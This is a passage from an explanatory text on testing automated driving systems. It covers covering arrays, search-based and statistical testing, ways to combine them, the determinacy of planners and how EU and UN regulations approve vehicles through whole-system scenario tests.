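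The researchers also tested determinacy. A system is determinate if, when a test starts from a state it passed through in an earlier drive, it behaves as it did in that drive. None of the eight systems was determinate when accelerating, and only one was determinate when braking. In one test, the system built into CARLA approached an intersection at 5 m/s, accelerated, and crossed safely ahead of another car. The researchers then started a new test from a point 2.7 m further along the same drive, with the same speeds and positions as before. This time the system accelerated less and collided with the other car.

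This is a serious problem for covering arrays, which rely on the scenarios within a class behaving alike. It is equally serious for a search limited to the most dangerous settings, because a system may fail at milder ones. Statistical sampling depends on neither assumption, since it only measures how often a representative set of drives fails. But it needs far more drives, so a tester cannot simply switch to it. Li and colleagues conclude that the necessary safety guarantees cannot be achieved unless developers design driving systems to be rational and determinate.

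The CARLA example also suggests that a driving system can take different branches in two tests with the same traffic at the moment of decision if one test starts at that moment and the other reaches it after several seconds of driving.

### Combining the methods

Because the methods have different weaknesses, a tester can use one to fill the gaps left by another. For a planner with readable branches, a combined procedure could look like this:

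1. Run a pairwise array and record which branches each test takes.
2. For each missing branch, start a branch-distance search from the test that came closest to it.
3. Search for collisions near the scenarios with the lowest time to collision, whichever branch they take.
4. Draw a separate sample by real-world frequency and estimate the failure rate from that sample alone.

The tester must not add the results of the first three steps to the sample in step 4, since they would distort the failure rate. The scenarios from the first two steps are also worth keeping as a regression suite, because retuning the planner can make a branch unreachable again.

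An array can also supply the starting scenarios for a genetic search. Each search in the emergency-braking study began with 40 random scenarios. If the tester instead chose the 40 most dangerous rows of the pairwise suite, the search would start from tests known to come close to a crash. The tester could include some rows for each type of road user to keep the search from concentrating on one type of crash.

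Birkemeyer and colleagues combined the methods within each scenario by covering the discrete values systematically and drawing the continuous ones at random. Their feedback step, which redraws the values if no other road user comes into view, required between 1.2% and 14% more simulation. However, it improved the mutation score by a statistically significant amount in only one of four comparisons, for their smallest set of scenarios. Stronger feedback, such as branch distance, might achieve more, but they did not test any.

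Klück and colleagues suggest choosing the method by stage of development. Early prototypes have so many faults that random tests may be enough. Search suits the middle of development, when engineers want to find failures quickly. Combination testing suits the final assessment, when they want to show that they have left nothing in the model untested. A team that measures branch coverage has a reason to run a small array earlier, because an uncovered branch may reveal a mistake in the parameter model that would otherwise affect every later test.

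None of the methods fully settles when to stop testing. A covering array has a last row, but the tester chooses its strength, and a search or random sample can continue indefinitely. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argues that the field still lacks a systematic stopping criterion. He proposes temporarily corrupting the messages between parts of the system, such as perception and planning, and checking whether any test fails. For example, the tester might delay by half a second the message that the left lane is occupied. If no test fails, the suite probably lacks a scenario in which that message matters. This would test interactions that branch coverage inside the planner misses, but Shin presents it as a research vision, not a finished method.

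### Why regulators test the whole vehicle

Regulators have to decide whether a vehicle is safe without choosing how its manufacturer builds the planner. EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of automated driving systems. According to Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, traditional vehicle approval does not work for these systems because nobody can fully inspect or verify their real-world behaviour in a laboratory. The regulation therefore relies on scenario tests of the whole system's behaviour rather than on examining how individual components work.

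A required level of decision coverage would also treat manufacturers unequally. Reaching 100% would be very difficult for a rule-based planner such as Apollo's, but a cost-based planner or a neural network can do so in a single planning cycle while performing only one manoeuvre. A regulator can check whether a vehicle stops for a pedestrian whichever of the three planners it uses.

The United Nations rules take a similar approach. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Besides providing the test evidence described earlier, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system (UN News, 2026). They must also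 write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can perform the entire driving task safely, and keep monitoring their vehicles after sale (GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the global technical regulation, *ADS*, 2026).

The rules leave much of the choice of tests to the manufacturer. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the working group explained in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer can therefore use covering arrays and decision coverage as supporting evidence in its safety case. They could help show that it chose its scenarios systematically, but they would not replace the driving tests.

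Eriksson criticises the European approach for approving vehicles before the uncertainty is resolved. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the vehicles are on sale, which in his view makes the public part of an experiment. Branch coverage could reduce some of that uncertainty. A manufacturer that records it during simulation can list the decision branches its planner has never executed in a test, then either test them or restrict the vehicle's operating conditions before a customer's car executes one.
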